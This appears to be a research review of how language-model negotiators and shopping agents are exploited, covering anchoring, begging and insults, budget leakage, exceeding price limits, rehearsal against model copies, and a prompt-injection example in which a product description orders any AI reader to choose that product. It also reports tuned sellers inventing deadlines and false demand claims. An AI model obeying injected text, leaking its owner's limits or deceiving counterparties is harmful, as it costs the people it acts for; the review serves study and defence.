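# How language-model negotiators and shopping agents are exploited: evidence from experiments, competitions and simulated markets

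## How language models bargain and what counts as exploiting one

Language-model negotiators are programs that haggle over prices for a person or a company. They use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read the other side's messages and write replies. Shopping agents search listings, compare sellers and buy. Since 2023, researchers have run such programs against one another in tens of thousands of simulated sales, and a few have let them trade real goods. Some of the agents lost money in ways that a counterparty could cause on purpose.

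The *target* is the agent whose losses a study measures. Its counterparty may simply bargain well, but may also have practised beforehand, since anyone can pay for access to most of the models that these agents run on. The main question about this evidence is how much of the counterparty's advantage comes from such practice and how much comes from weaknesses that any counterparty could use at a first meeting.

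### The parts of a negotiating agent

A general-purpose model becomes a buyer or a seller through its system prompt, a block of private text that it reads before the conversation starts. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used prompts with four parts. The background gave both sides the product's features and retail price, and gave the buyer a budget and the seller the wholesale cost. The goal was the lowest price for the buyer and the highest profit for the seller. The constraint was to reject any deal over budget or below cost. The last part gave guidelines on conduct, including a request not to reveal the budget unless necessary. These instructions are all in plain English, and nothing in the set-up forces the model to obey them.

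The budget and the wholesale cost serve as *reservation prices*, the most a buyer will pay and the least a seller will accept. Each side normally keeps its reservation price private.

Buyer and seller then take turns writing messages, and it can be unclear whether a message makes an offer, as when a buyer writes that $70 "might be doable". Zhu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read every round, pick out the latest price and judge whether the buyer had accepted, refused or wanted to go on. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. Its agents talk through one software command and make binding offers through another, so the program records each offer and ignores prices mentioned in the messages. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues,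 2026) divides every turn into hidden reasoning, dialogue and a formal action such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit. The software deletes the reasoning before the other side sees the turn.

That deletion matters because the hidden notes can contain the buyer's budget. In the sample turn that Liu and colleagues print, the notes mention a $50 budget a line or two above a public offer of $35. The same model writes both, so the budget stays out of the dialogue only if the model leaves it out. A counterparty can write anything, but only offers are binding, so an attack has to influence the offers the target makes or accepts.

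### Scoring a sale

In an invented sale, a seller who paid $60 for a bicycle will accept no less, and the buyer will pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices. The *bargaining range* is every price between them, and both sides gain at any price inside it. The buyer and seller settle at $70.

The buyer has saved $30 of the $40 at stake, a *surplus share* of 75%. The seller has the other 25%. With *b* for the buyer's limit, *s* for the seller's and *p* for the price:

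buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

seller's share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

Neither party can work this out during the talks, because each knows only its own limit. An experimenter who set both limits can, but in a real market usually nobody can, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

Surplus share describes only deals that closed. The *deal rate* is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, and a bad agent can score well on either measure alone. Suppose one buyer agent never pays more than $70 for that bicycle and closes four deals in ten, while a softer one pays $80 and closes nine. The tough agent's surplus share is 75% and the soft agent's is 50%, but over ten attempts the tough agent saves its owner $120 and the soft one saves $180. Bergemann and colleagues therefore rank models by surplus share multiplied by deal rate, which gives 30%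 and 45% here. Zhu and colleagues found both kinds of failure among their seller agents. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit rate per sale but closed too few sales, while GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed many sales at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and deal rate and made the largest total profit.

A high deal rate is desirable only where a bargaining range exists. If the buyer's limit is $50 and the seller's cost is $60, any price leaves at least one side worse off, so the right result is no deal. About 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated have no bargaining range, and they report these separately. Liu and colleagues use a single score for the buyer: its share of the surplus if a deal closes, zero if the talks fail, and a negative number, down to −1, if it exceeds its budget. Figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable, because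 a "share" of 40% may or may not include failed negotiations.

### Three losses that go by one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, but notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. Experiments on language models mostly use the word in this morally neutral sense. They can measure how much an agent lost and to which tactic, but whether the tactic was unfair is a separate question, and the answer differs across three kinds of loss that the literature tends to group together.

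A target can end up with **a worse price within the range** that both sides would accept. The buyer pays $95 for the bicycle when it might have paid $70, though it still comes out $5 ahead. This is often ordinary hard bargaining, in which the seller opens high, concedes slowly and waits. The high opening works as an *anchor*, an early price that pulls the final price towards itself, and people have long used anchors on each other. The loss starts to look like exploitation when it happens because the target revealed a secret it was supposed to keep or believed something false.

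Zhu and colleagues found a clear case of exploitation when they gave some buyers a budget 20% above the retail price. Sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them. The sellers then quoted prices near that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. The purchases stayed within budget, but the owner paid more than retail. According to the encyclopedia, John Locke thought the just price was the going market rate and that it was wrong to charge one person more because of that person's particular distress. By that standard, a price set above retail because the buyer revealed its budget is hard to justify. A price of $95 for the bicycle may be just if similar bicycles sell for $95.

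*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage directly. A second model, which has never seen the agent's private instructions, reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct them. A judge then scores how much it recovered, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had a leakage score of 37%. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, disclosed a tenant's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. The agent's owner loses money only if the other side uses the leaked information to set its price, so a leakage score measures exposure and gives little indication of financial loss.

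**A deal beyond one's own limit.** The buyer pays $105 for the bicycle, or the seller accepts $55. The agent's owner would have been better off with no deal. The other side's hard bargaining hardly excuses the agent, which could have refused without losing anything and had been instructed to do so. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost in their tests. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini each in 2% to 3%.

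A weak model can violate its price limit by misreading a number even when the seller is honest, so the violation rate is evidence of exploitation only if it rises when the counterparty uses some tactic. Such violations are also the easiest of these losses to prevent, at least where offers are formal, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare a price with a limit. Liu and colleagues do something close to this in their simulator, which intercepts any seller turn that goes below cost, so the buyer can push the price down to the seller's cost but not below it.

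A buyer can also choose the wrong seller, paying $70 for a poor bicycle when the next listing had a better one at the same price. Surplus share does not reflect this mistake, because measured against the $100 limit, the buyer still appears to have captured 75% of the surplus.

To test for exploitation, Huang and colleagues first fix the choice that the owner's constraints, preferences and unmanipulated evidence support. They then add manipulated material and check whether the agent still makes that choice. In their financial-advice cases, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations after reading fabricated endorsements and appeals to urgency. Legitimate persuasion can also change a buyer's choice, as when a seller points out that a rival's bicycle has no brakes. The benchmark avoids this difficulty because the added material carries no valid information, but the difficulty would arise in a market.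 Huang and colleagues judge whether a decision rests on evidence that the owner authorised, regardless of whether outside claims are true, so an agent that acted on an accurate tip from a stranger could fail their test.

*Prompt injection* is the tactic furthest from salesmanship. A counterparty writes text that the target wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a product description might include a line ordering any AI reader to choose that product. The seller makes no argument for the product, and the same technique could also make an agent reveal its budget or go past its limit.

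### Practising on a copy

*Offline rehearsal* means practising against a copy of the target, or of its underlying model, before the real encounter. A buyer may be able to rehearse this way against a language model, but not against a human car dealer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found that most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, which anyone can query for a fee.

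Rehearsing a negotiation with a language model is cheap. Bergemann and colleagues list GPT-4.1 at $2 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) read and $8 per million written, and a ten-round negotiation in their simulator can approach 16,000 tokens. Even if the model reread a transcript of that length at each of ten turns, one rehearsal would cost about 40 cents and a thousand about $400. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations in a tournament between five models and 19,200 more to test their own agents.

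Rehearsal produces a *tuned agent*, one whose instructions, weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) or product text somebody has adjusted beforehand by testing them against some model. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is easier against a fixed opponent. Once the other player stops changing, the game becomes an ordinary learning problem, and any standard method of learning from trial and reward can search for the best response to that player. *Exploitability*, a standard quantity in game theory, is based on how much a player gains by switching to its best response. In bargaining nobody can compute the best response exactly, so a tuned agent gives only a lower bound on how much a target could lose.

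A copy of the model still lacks the real target's private instructions, so anyone practising against it must invent reservation prices, goals and house rules. These guesses matter because, as Zhu and colleagues warn, the behaviour of these models is highly sensitive to the wording of prompts. Sometimes they must also guess the model, since nine of the 30 agents in the index let the user choose among providers. A trick that works only on an invented prompt is of little use against the real target, while one that works across hundreds of varied prompts and limits has better prospects, though it may no longer be specific to this model.

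A *generic weakness* is a flaw that a counterparty can exploit without practising on the particular target, usually because many models share it. Shared flaws are plausible because most companies train their models to be fluent and agreeable, and Bergemann and colleagues trace several bargaining failures to training that rewards these qualities.

### Separating practice from common weakness

Let S(*a*, *t*) be the surplus share that agent *a* takes from target *t*. Let *k* be the known target, the one that the agent practised on. The gain from tuning is

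S(tuned, *k*) − S(untuned, *k*).

Now run a *transfer test*: put the same two agents up against an unseen target *u*, which played no part in the tuning. The difference

S(tuned, *u*) − S(untuned, *u*)

shows how much of the gain carries over. Subtract it from the gain against *k*, and the remainder is a first estimate of what was specific to *k*. If tuning raises an agent's share from 40% to 70% against the known target and from 35% to 55% against the unseen one, the gain is 30 points, of which 20 carried over and 10 did not. Where a study reports deal rates, the same sum works on surplus share times deal rate. That keeps a tuned agent from looking good merely because it abandons every awkward sale.

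The idea has a precedent in games. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together and then swapped the partners. In a game of laser tag, agents scored 30.4 on average with the partner they had trained with and 20.0 with a stranger trained in the same way, a loss of 34%. The loss reached 72% on a larger map and almost disappeared in a game about gathering apples, so its size depends on how much the task rewards knowing the other player. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of game. In some, players can be ranked from weak to strong, and an improvement against one opponent helps against the rest. Others are like rock-paper-scissors, where beating one opponent may mean losing to another. Haggling probably has some of both. Even a gain that carries over to new opponents could come from general bargaining skill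 or from exploiting a weakness that many opponents share, and the subtraction does not separate the two.

The measure has a worse problem when *u* is a harder bargainer than *k*. The simplest form of this mistake is to conclude that the tuned agent's skill was specific to *k* only because it earns less from *u*. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this. Their agents trained against GPT-4.1 and took smaller shares from o3-mini, which they had not trained against, but so did the same models before any training, because o3-mini concedes less. Including the untuned agent in the calculation corrects for that difference.

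The comparison doesn't correct for everything, because a tough target can also shrink the difference between two agents. If *u* never concedes anything, both agents score zero against it, nothing appears to carry over, and the whole gain against *k* looks target-specific even if the agent learned only sound bargaining. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* describes the general problem that, on a scale with a floor and a ceiling, a difference between two differences can appear or disappear with the choice of units. Suppose tuning lifts an agent from 30% to 70% against *k* and from 5% to 22% against a much tougher *u*. In percentage points the gains are 40 and 17, which leaves 23 points to attribute to practice on *k*. In odds, the agent's share divided by its opponent's, both gains are a little over fivefold, so neither looks specific to its target. Percentage points track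 money, so they are the right unit for the size of a loss, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits the psychologist Geoff Loftus's 1978 argument that a change of scale can remove such a pattern only if the lines on the graph do not cross. This suggests a stronger test for bargaining: tune one agent against *k* and a second against *u*, then test each on both. If each agent outscores the other on the target it was tuned against, the ranking flips, and no change of units can undo that. The test requires twice as much training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tuned against a single seller and report the four figures that the simple subtraction needs.

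An easier improvement is to use several unseen targets, so that the result doesn't depend on one model that concedes unusually little. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) partly does this by testing a trained seller against buyers sampled from a pool of three. But the three are snapshots of one buyer's training run, taken at steps 50, 60 and 70, so a flaw that they all share may be missing from another company's model.

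## Bargaining experiments with anchors and emotional pressure

The simplest way to test whether a negotiating model can be exploited is to give its opponent one crude tactic and no practice. Researchers add a sentence to the opponent's prompt telling it to open high or to beg, leave the target's prompt unchanged, and measure the effect on the price. Any counterparty could use a tactic that works under these conditions.

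### NegotiationArena and the first price

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a program that runs bargaining games between models. In its buyer-seller game, the seller has one object that cost 40 "ZUPs" (an invented currency) to make. The buyer has 100 ZUPs and values the object at 60. Each side knows only its own figure. The seller names the first price, and the two sides then take turns for up to ten rounds.

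GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 played 60 games in every pairing and order. In most pairings the average agreed price was below 50, the middle of the bargaining range, so these models did better as buyers than as sellers. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid about 41.

Bianchi and colleagues tested for anchoring by having GPT-4 play itself 100 times, with the seller's cost drawn from 20 to 40 and the buyer's valuation from 60 to 80. Games that opened at a higher price tended to end at a higher price, with a rank correlation of 0.716 (1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order by either price). Counteroffers also tended to follow the average of the previous two offers. Bianchi and colleagues interpreted this as a habit of splitting the difference, which would explain how a high opening pulls up the final price.

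The correlation probably overstates that pull. A seller with a cost of 40 has reason to open higher than one with a cost of 20, and it also has to finish higher, even against a buyer that ignores opening prices.

### Why splitting the difference rewards an extreme opening

In the bicycle example from the previous section, the seller will accept as little as $60 and the buyer will pay up to $100. If the seller opens at $100, the buyer counters with $60 and they meet halfway, the price is $80 and they split the surplus equally. If the seller opens at $130 and the buyer still counters with $60, the halfway price is $95 and the seller's share of the surplus rises from 50% to 87.5%. Each dollar the seller adds to the opening price raises the final price by 50 cents.

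The effect is weaker if neither side accepts the first midpoint and both keep splitting the last two offers. With an opening of *a* and a first counteroffer of *c*, the offers then close in on

*c* + (*a* − *c*) / 3,

which is about $73 after the $100 opening and $83 after the $130 one. The seller still gains 33 cents per extra dollar.

The effect is much stronger if the buyer bases its counteroffer on the asking price. Suppose a buyer always offers 20% below the ask and then splits the difference with the seller. If the seller opens at $100, the buyer offers $80 and they settle at $90. If the seller opens at $110, the buyer offers $88 and they settle at $99, so each extra dollar in the asking price raises the final price by 90 cents.

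If the buyer answered the $130 opening with $30, the midpoint would return to $80, so only the side with the more moderate first offer loses money by splitting the difference. A seller can also open too high. If it opens at $150 and the buyer counters with $60, the midpoint is $105, which is above the buyer's limit, and the sale may fail.

### Later models facing a high opening

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, changed the seller's instructions but kept the goods the same, so sellers' costs did not differ between conditions. In each condition, they ran 161 items from a collection of Craigslist haggling dialogues twice, with randomly chosen personalities, for a total of 322 negotiations. In the first condition, neither side had advice about anchoring. In the second, the prompt told the seller to start above its target price,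 without saying by how much. The third added a warning about the tactic to the buyer's prompt.

The agents had target prices to aim for but no firm limits. Takenami and colleagues report utility scores, which the table converts into a position between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%).

| Buyer | Seller | No advice | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
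| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 70% | 97% | 84% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 50% | 67% | 49% |

Every buyer paid more when the seller opened with a high price. GPT-4o paid almost exactly what the seller had originally wanted, so its haggling only removed the seller's markup.

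In an apartment example from Takenami and colleagues, the seller hoped for $2,550 and the buyer for $1,530. Without advice, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. With the advice, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300, whereas splitting the difference with the same counteroffer would have raised the price by only $100. Each result comes from a single conversation, so this could be chance. It could also mean that a seller told to anchor bargains harder throughout. In that case, the table shows the effect of the whole instruction, and only part of that effect comes from the opening price.

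*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the opening price. Its sellers opened at $550 for a camera in one market and at $520 in another, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. The average final price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer.

The last two buyers in the table, o1 and QwQ, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Takenami and colleagues conclude that this protects against anchoring. QwQ is good evidence for that, because its developers built it from Qwen2.5, and it lost about 17 points to the high opening offer while Qwen2.5 lost 27. The evidence from o1 is weaker, because without a warning it lost 28 points and GPT-4o lost 26. However, GPT-4o may not have been able to lose much more if sellers rarely hold out for more than their own target.

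With a warning, o1 did clearly better than GPT-4o. Takenami and colleagues read 50 cases by hand in which both buyers were warned and faced the same opening price, and o1 got the lower price in 35 of them. In the apartment sale, which opened at $2,850, GPT-4o paid $2,400 and o1 paid $1,950. But o1 was also the better buyer without an anchor (55%, against 73% for GPT-4o), so some of those 35 wins probably had nothing to do with resisting the anchor.

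After each negotiation, both agents filled in a 16-question satisfaction survey that psychologists designed for people. In 32 of another 50 cases read by hand, GPT-4o buyers gave higher ratings when the seller had anchored, even though prices were higher. But the average change over all 322 negotiations was small; the buyers' rating of the process, for example, rose from 5.30 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers treat a large discount from an inflated price as a success. An owner will learn very little by asking such an agent whether it got a good deal.

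### Correlations in newer models

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the 100-game NegotiationArena test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each playing itself. Because costs and valuations varied, they rescaled each price to its position in the bargaining range, from 0 at the seller's limit to 1 at the buyer's. The correlation between first and final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

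They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and found that more randomness did not weaken the correlation in either model. At temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, Gemini's correlation was 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, which is no real change with 100 games at each temperature. Claude's rose from 0.71 to 0.78 to 0.90, too large an increase to be due to chance.

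With both models, the final price was close to the opening price, closer than the midpoint between the opening price and a low counteroffer would be. Buyers would produce this pattern if they based their counteroffers on the asking price or if they accepted very early. Very early acceptance also occurs in simulated marketplaces.

Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with very different costs opened at the same few prices, above all 50 and other multiples of 5. They call this pattern semantic anchoring and regard it as a bias towards familiar numbers. It may well be one, but it also hides the seller's cost, which a buyer could work out if the opening price tracked it closely.

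The round openings can also distort the correlations. Suppose that in two games the seller opens at 50 and sells at 45. In one game the limits are 20 and 70, so the rescaled opening is 0.60 and the rescaled final price is 0.50. In the other the limits are 40 and 70, so the same prices become 0.33 and 0.17. After rescaling, a higher opening appears to lead to a higher final price, although the actual prices were the same in both games. Rescaling therefore removes one source of false correlation but adds another. Correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 are consistent with strong anchoring but don't establish it.

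Liang and Xu (2026) handle this better in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* by analysing high-demand and low-demand buyers separately. Their buyers negotiate a quantity and a total payment with a supplier, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In 1,080 negotiations that the buyer opened, the correlation between first and final quantity was 0.911 overall, but only 0.349 among high-demand buyers and 0.310 among low-demand buyers. Most of the overall correlation arose because buyers who expected to sell more asked for more at the start and got more at the end.

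For the payment, by contrast, the correlation was 0.862 overall and still 0.687 and 0.628 within the two groups, so the opening offer on money does seem to matter in models of this generation. But even these groups mix nine models, and a model that opens low may also be more stubborn later. The same problem affects tournaments, where each model chooses its own opening. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to model-against-model tests, that nobody can tell how much of a result is due to the opponent. It uses a scripted opponent instead, and each of its 13 agents faces the same 1,800 episodes. A script like that could present the same anchor to every target.

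For GPT-4o and other models of about its age, the evidence that a high opening offer raises the price comes from experiments that changed the seller's opening offer or instructions. For later models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the evidence is still correlational, though the payment figures are hard to explain without some anchoring.

### Begging, insults and assigned moods

Bianchi and colleagues also tested emotional pressure. In 80 games per pairing, an ordinary GPT-4 was the first player, and the second was a GPT-4 told either to fake desperation and beg or to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent. Begging improved payoffs by up to about 20%.

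The results for insults are more mixed. In one game, the first player has $100 and the two players must agree how to divide it, or both get nothing. A second player who insulted the first came out ahead in 82% of games that didn't end in a tie, whereas an ordinary second player almost never got more than half. Yet both kinds of second player averaged about $49, because some games with insults ended without a deal. The 82% excludes those games, since Bianchi and colleagues count a game with no exchange as a tie and leave ties out of the win rate.

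A transcript in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) suggests how begging might work. The buyer can pay up to 60 ZUPs. In its private reasoning, it identifies the seller's emotional appeal as a probable tactic and decides to ignore it, then offers 40. The seller pleads that 50 is its absolute minimum. This time the buyer reasons that the seller's emotional state suggests the figure is genuine, though the seller has given no evidence for it, and that pushing further might make the seller walk away. One transcript can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a model can recognise a tactic and still be swayed by it two turns later.

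In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) ran a much larger test, with 350 products and five models. The same model played both sides, and the prompt gave each side one of six moods, including a neutral one. The buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half the negotiations, so even perfect agents would have made a sale in only 50% of them. Neutral buyers made a deal in 15.3% of negotiations, happy buyers in 28.9% and angry buyers in 0.39%.

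Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, by 12.7% of the retail price per round compared with 6.3%. (The dollar figures imply that Luca and colleagues divided by a single average price of about $1.5 million, so the 30 properties in the sample dominate this measure.) But the anger prompt hurt the agent using it more than the target, because the buyer decides whether to accept, and 87% of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in rejection.

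Fearful buyers got the best prices, 17.4% below retail against 10.1% for happy buyers and 8.6% for neutral ones, but they reached a deal in only 3.5% of attempts. Multiplying discount by deal rate gives a rough saving per attempt of 0.6% of the retail price for fearful buyers, 1.3% for neutral ones and 2.9% for happy ones, so by this measure a happy agent would serve its owner best.

The mood prompts also included instructions on how to behave. The fear prompt, for instance, included instructions to protect margins and avoid risky concessions, which might well get a better price without any display of fear. Luca and colleagues reran the test with only the mood labels and found similar deal rates, so the labels do affect whether a sale happens. It is less clear whether they also explain the differences in price.

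The evidence on emotional pressure is weaker than the evidence on anchoring. The clearest result, the gain from begging, comes from one model released in 2023, and the larger study mainly shows how a mood affects the agent that displays it. An agent tuned to use emotional tactics might do better. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers whose emotional tactics were optimised learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about demand.

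### Human bias or bargaining convention

Takenami and colleagues give the usual explanation for anchoring in language models, which is that the models picked up human cognitive biases from text that people wrote. Some evidence from outside bargaining supports this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to trace 32 cognitive biases to a model's initial training on text, its later training on instructions, or chance variation between training runs. It concluded that the biases originate in the initial training and that later training modifies them. The price experiments also fit the explanation, because warning a model about an anchor doesn't remove the anchor's effect, and the same is true of people.

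But splitting the difference is not necessarily a bias. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that offers halfway between the previous two were clearly the most common in all seven real settings they studied, including used-car dealers, eBay, insurance claims, Indian auto-rickshaws and international tariff talks.

They also explain why splitting the difference can be reasonable. Suppose a seller asks $100 for a bicycle and the buyer refuses and offers $50. From the refusal alone, the seller can't rule out that the bicycle is worth nearly $100 to this buyer. If the seller then refuses $50, the buyer can't rule out that the seller would accept slightly more. The most they can hope to share is the $50 between the two offers, and a price of $75 divides it equally without either having to reveal a limit. People also accept an even split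 more often than an offer slightly better for them. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), the published version of the study, adds that offering an even split makes the other side less likely to walk out.

An anchoring bias and a convention of splitting the difference both predict that a high opening will raise the price, so the experiments with high openings can't decide between them. Their predictions differ when an offer is absurd. Keniston and colleagues found that human sellers were less likely to propose an even split after an extremely low bid. This reluctance makes the convention safe to follow because it protects sellers from absurd bids, and a bias would not provide that protection.

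In one test, Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-4, playing the buyer, a valuation about ten times the seller's cost, so that almost any asking price was a bargain. In 41% of games the buyer responded by offering more than the seller had asked for, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treats negotiating as meeting in the middle. Aiming halfway between a low asking price and its own very high valuation would produce this mistake. Meeting in the middle can be sensible, but a cooperative convention would not recommend it here.

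Language models don't always bargain as people do. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiators with four small OpenAI models in the same house sale. Both sides knew the asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, midway between those limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, even though the high asking price should have worked as an anchor in the seller's favour. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their limits early.

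A third influence, eagerness to agree, would account for that. It would make a seller abandon its price limit as readily as it makes a buyer follow a high opening offer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people kept to fair exchanges, while language models tended to make concessions and look for offers the other side would accept. Most plausibly, the models learned the human convention of splitting the difference from text without reliably learning when people depart from it, and training that rewards agreeableness makes the problem worse. However, the direct evidence of splitting comes mostly from GPT-4, and the later models may reach similar prices in another way.

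### A weakness that needs no rehearsal

Opening high is the best example so far of a weakness shared across models. When each of four models from three companies played itself, one sentence of advice to the seller moved the final price in the same direction every time, by 26 to 44 points in the table. The advice named no model or price, so the seller didn't need to know which model it was facing. Because each model played both sides, we can't tell how much of the effect came from a forceful seller and how much from a weak buyer.

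These experiments used fixed tactics rather than tuned agents, so they can't measure how much practice would add, and the losses they record are a minimum. A seller that had practised against a copy of the buyer could look for the highest opening price the buyer would accept without giving up, which would differ between models and perhaps between prompts. A buyer that had practised could learn that a particular model opens at 50 whatever its costs are, and so ignore that number. Practice might help most with insults. They brought no gain on average only because some games collapsed, and a player that knew how much abuse its target would tolerate could avoid some of those collapses and keep the larger shares.

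## Tournaments between models with no special preparation

Two models with identical instructions rarely bargain equally well. In these tournaments, researchers give every model the same prompt and have each one buy from and sell to the others. Because no model has practised against the others, the gap between strong and weak models is a baseline for judging how much practice helps. Switching to a better model requires no practice, so training an agent against a known target is worthwhile only if it earns more than switching would.

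### Five models and 15,000 sales

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five models from three companies. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, and a bargaining range existed for only 400 of them. The seller posted a price, the buyer answered, and they took turns making binding offers for up to ten rounds.

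All five models received the same prompt, which included advice to anchor by opening aggressively and to make smaller concessions as the talks went on. They differed in how they carried out the anchoring. The table averages each model's results over all five opponents and includes only products with a bargaining range.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of cost |
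|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

An owner who replaced GPT-4.1 with o3 would have gained 19 points of surplus as a seller and 13 as a buyer. o3 also had the highest deal rate in both roles, so it did not lose sales by getting better prices. Buyers' shares of the surplus ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini-2.5-Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. For the bicycle with limits of $60 and $100, the buyers would have paid about $95 and $75.

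The advantage hardly depended on the opponent. As a seller, o3 took 15 to 23 points more than GPT-4.1 did from each of the five buyers. Every buyer did worst against o3, second worst against Gemini-2.5-Pro and best against DeepSeek-V3. If each model is given one score as a buyer and another as a seller, adding the buyer's score to the seller's reproduces all 25 results to within about four points. So these models can be ranked, with no rock-paper-scissors pattern. A tournament can't show how much more a seller could take by practising on one of them.

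Sellers did better than buyers overall, taking about 63% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller moving first. The way they set each side's price limit may also have helped sellers. Both sides could look up past prices, and every seller's cost was 10% to 40% below the lowest of them, so a buyer that treated a past price as fair gave the seller a profit. Because sellers did better overall, o3's 77% share as a seller and 47% as a buyer don't show that it sells better than it buys.

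### How an anchor followed by concessions finds a buyer's limit

A seller who doesn't know the most a buyer would pay can find out by starting high and lowering the price in small steps, if the buyer accepts as soon as the price drops below that limit. Suppose three buyers each want a bicycle that costs the seller $60, and their limits are $70, $100 and $130. The best single price is $100, which two of them will pay, for a profit of $80. If the seller instead starts at $180 with each buyer and comes down, they pay just under $70, $100 and $130, and the profit is almost $120. Economists call charging buyers different prices in this way price discrimination.

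The opening price has to be high, because a seller that starts at $110 can never charge anyone $130. The buyers also have to be impatient. A buyer that expected the price to keep falling would turn down $130 and $100 and wait for something near $60, and the seller would learn nothing about that buyer's limit.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling this way. o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. In an average round, it then gave up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its cost, more than any other seller. At those averages, o3's successive offers for the bicycle would be about $182, $115, $85 and $71, and GPT-4.1's would be $124, $91, $75 and $67. o3 would still ask more at every step, even though it conceded faster.

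Gemini-2.5-Pro did almost as well without the extreme opening. It started at the same multiple of cost as GPT-4.1, so the opening price can't explain the 15-point difference between them. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave up only 43% of the distance per round, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1, and bargained for about one round longer. Its firmness also led to the lowest deal rate of the five sellers.

Whether o3 discovered buyers' limits is less certain. It took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself, but those two buyers were negotiating over the same products, so the difference reflects how hard they resisted. A proper test would change only the buyer's limit and see whether the price followed. The nearest evidence comes from GPT-4.1's purchases from o3, in which GPT-4.1 kept 13% of the surplus in the fifth of cases with the lowest limits and 23% in the fifth with the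 highest. Prices rose with the limits, but more expensive products also tend to have higher limits. Buyers that split the difference with a high opening price would produce much of the same pattern.

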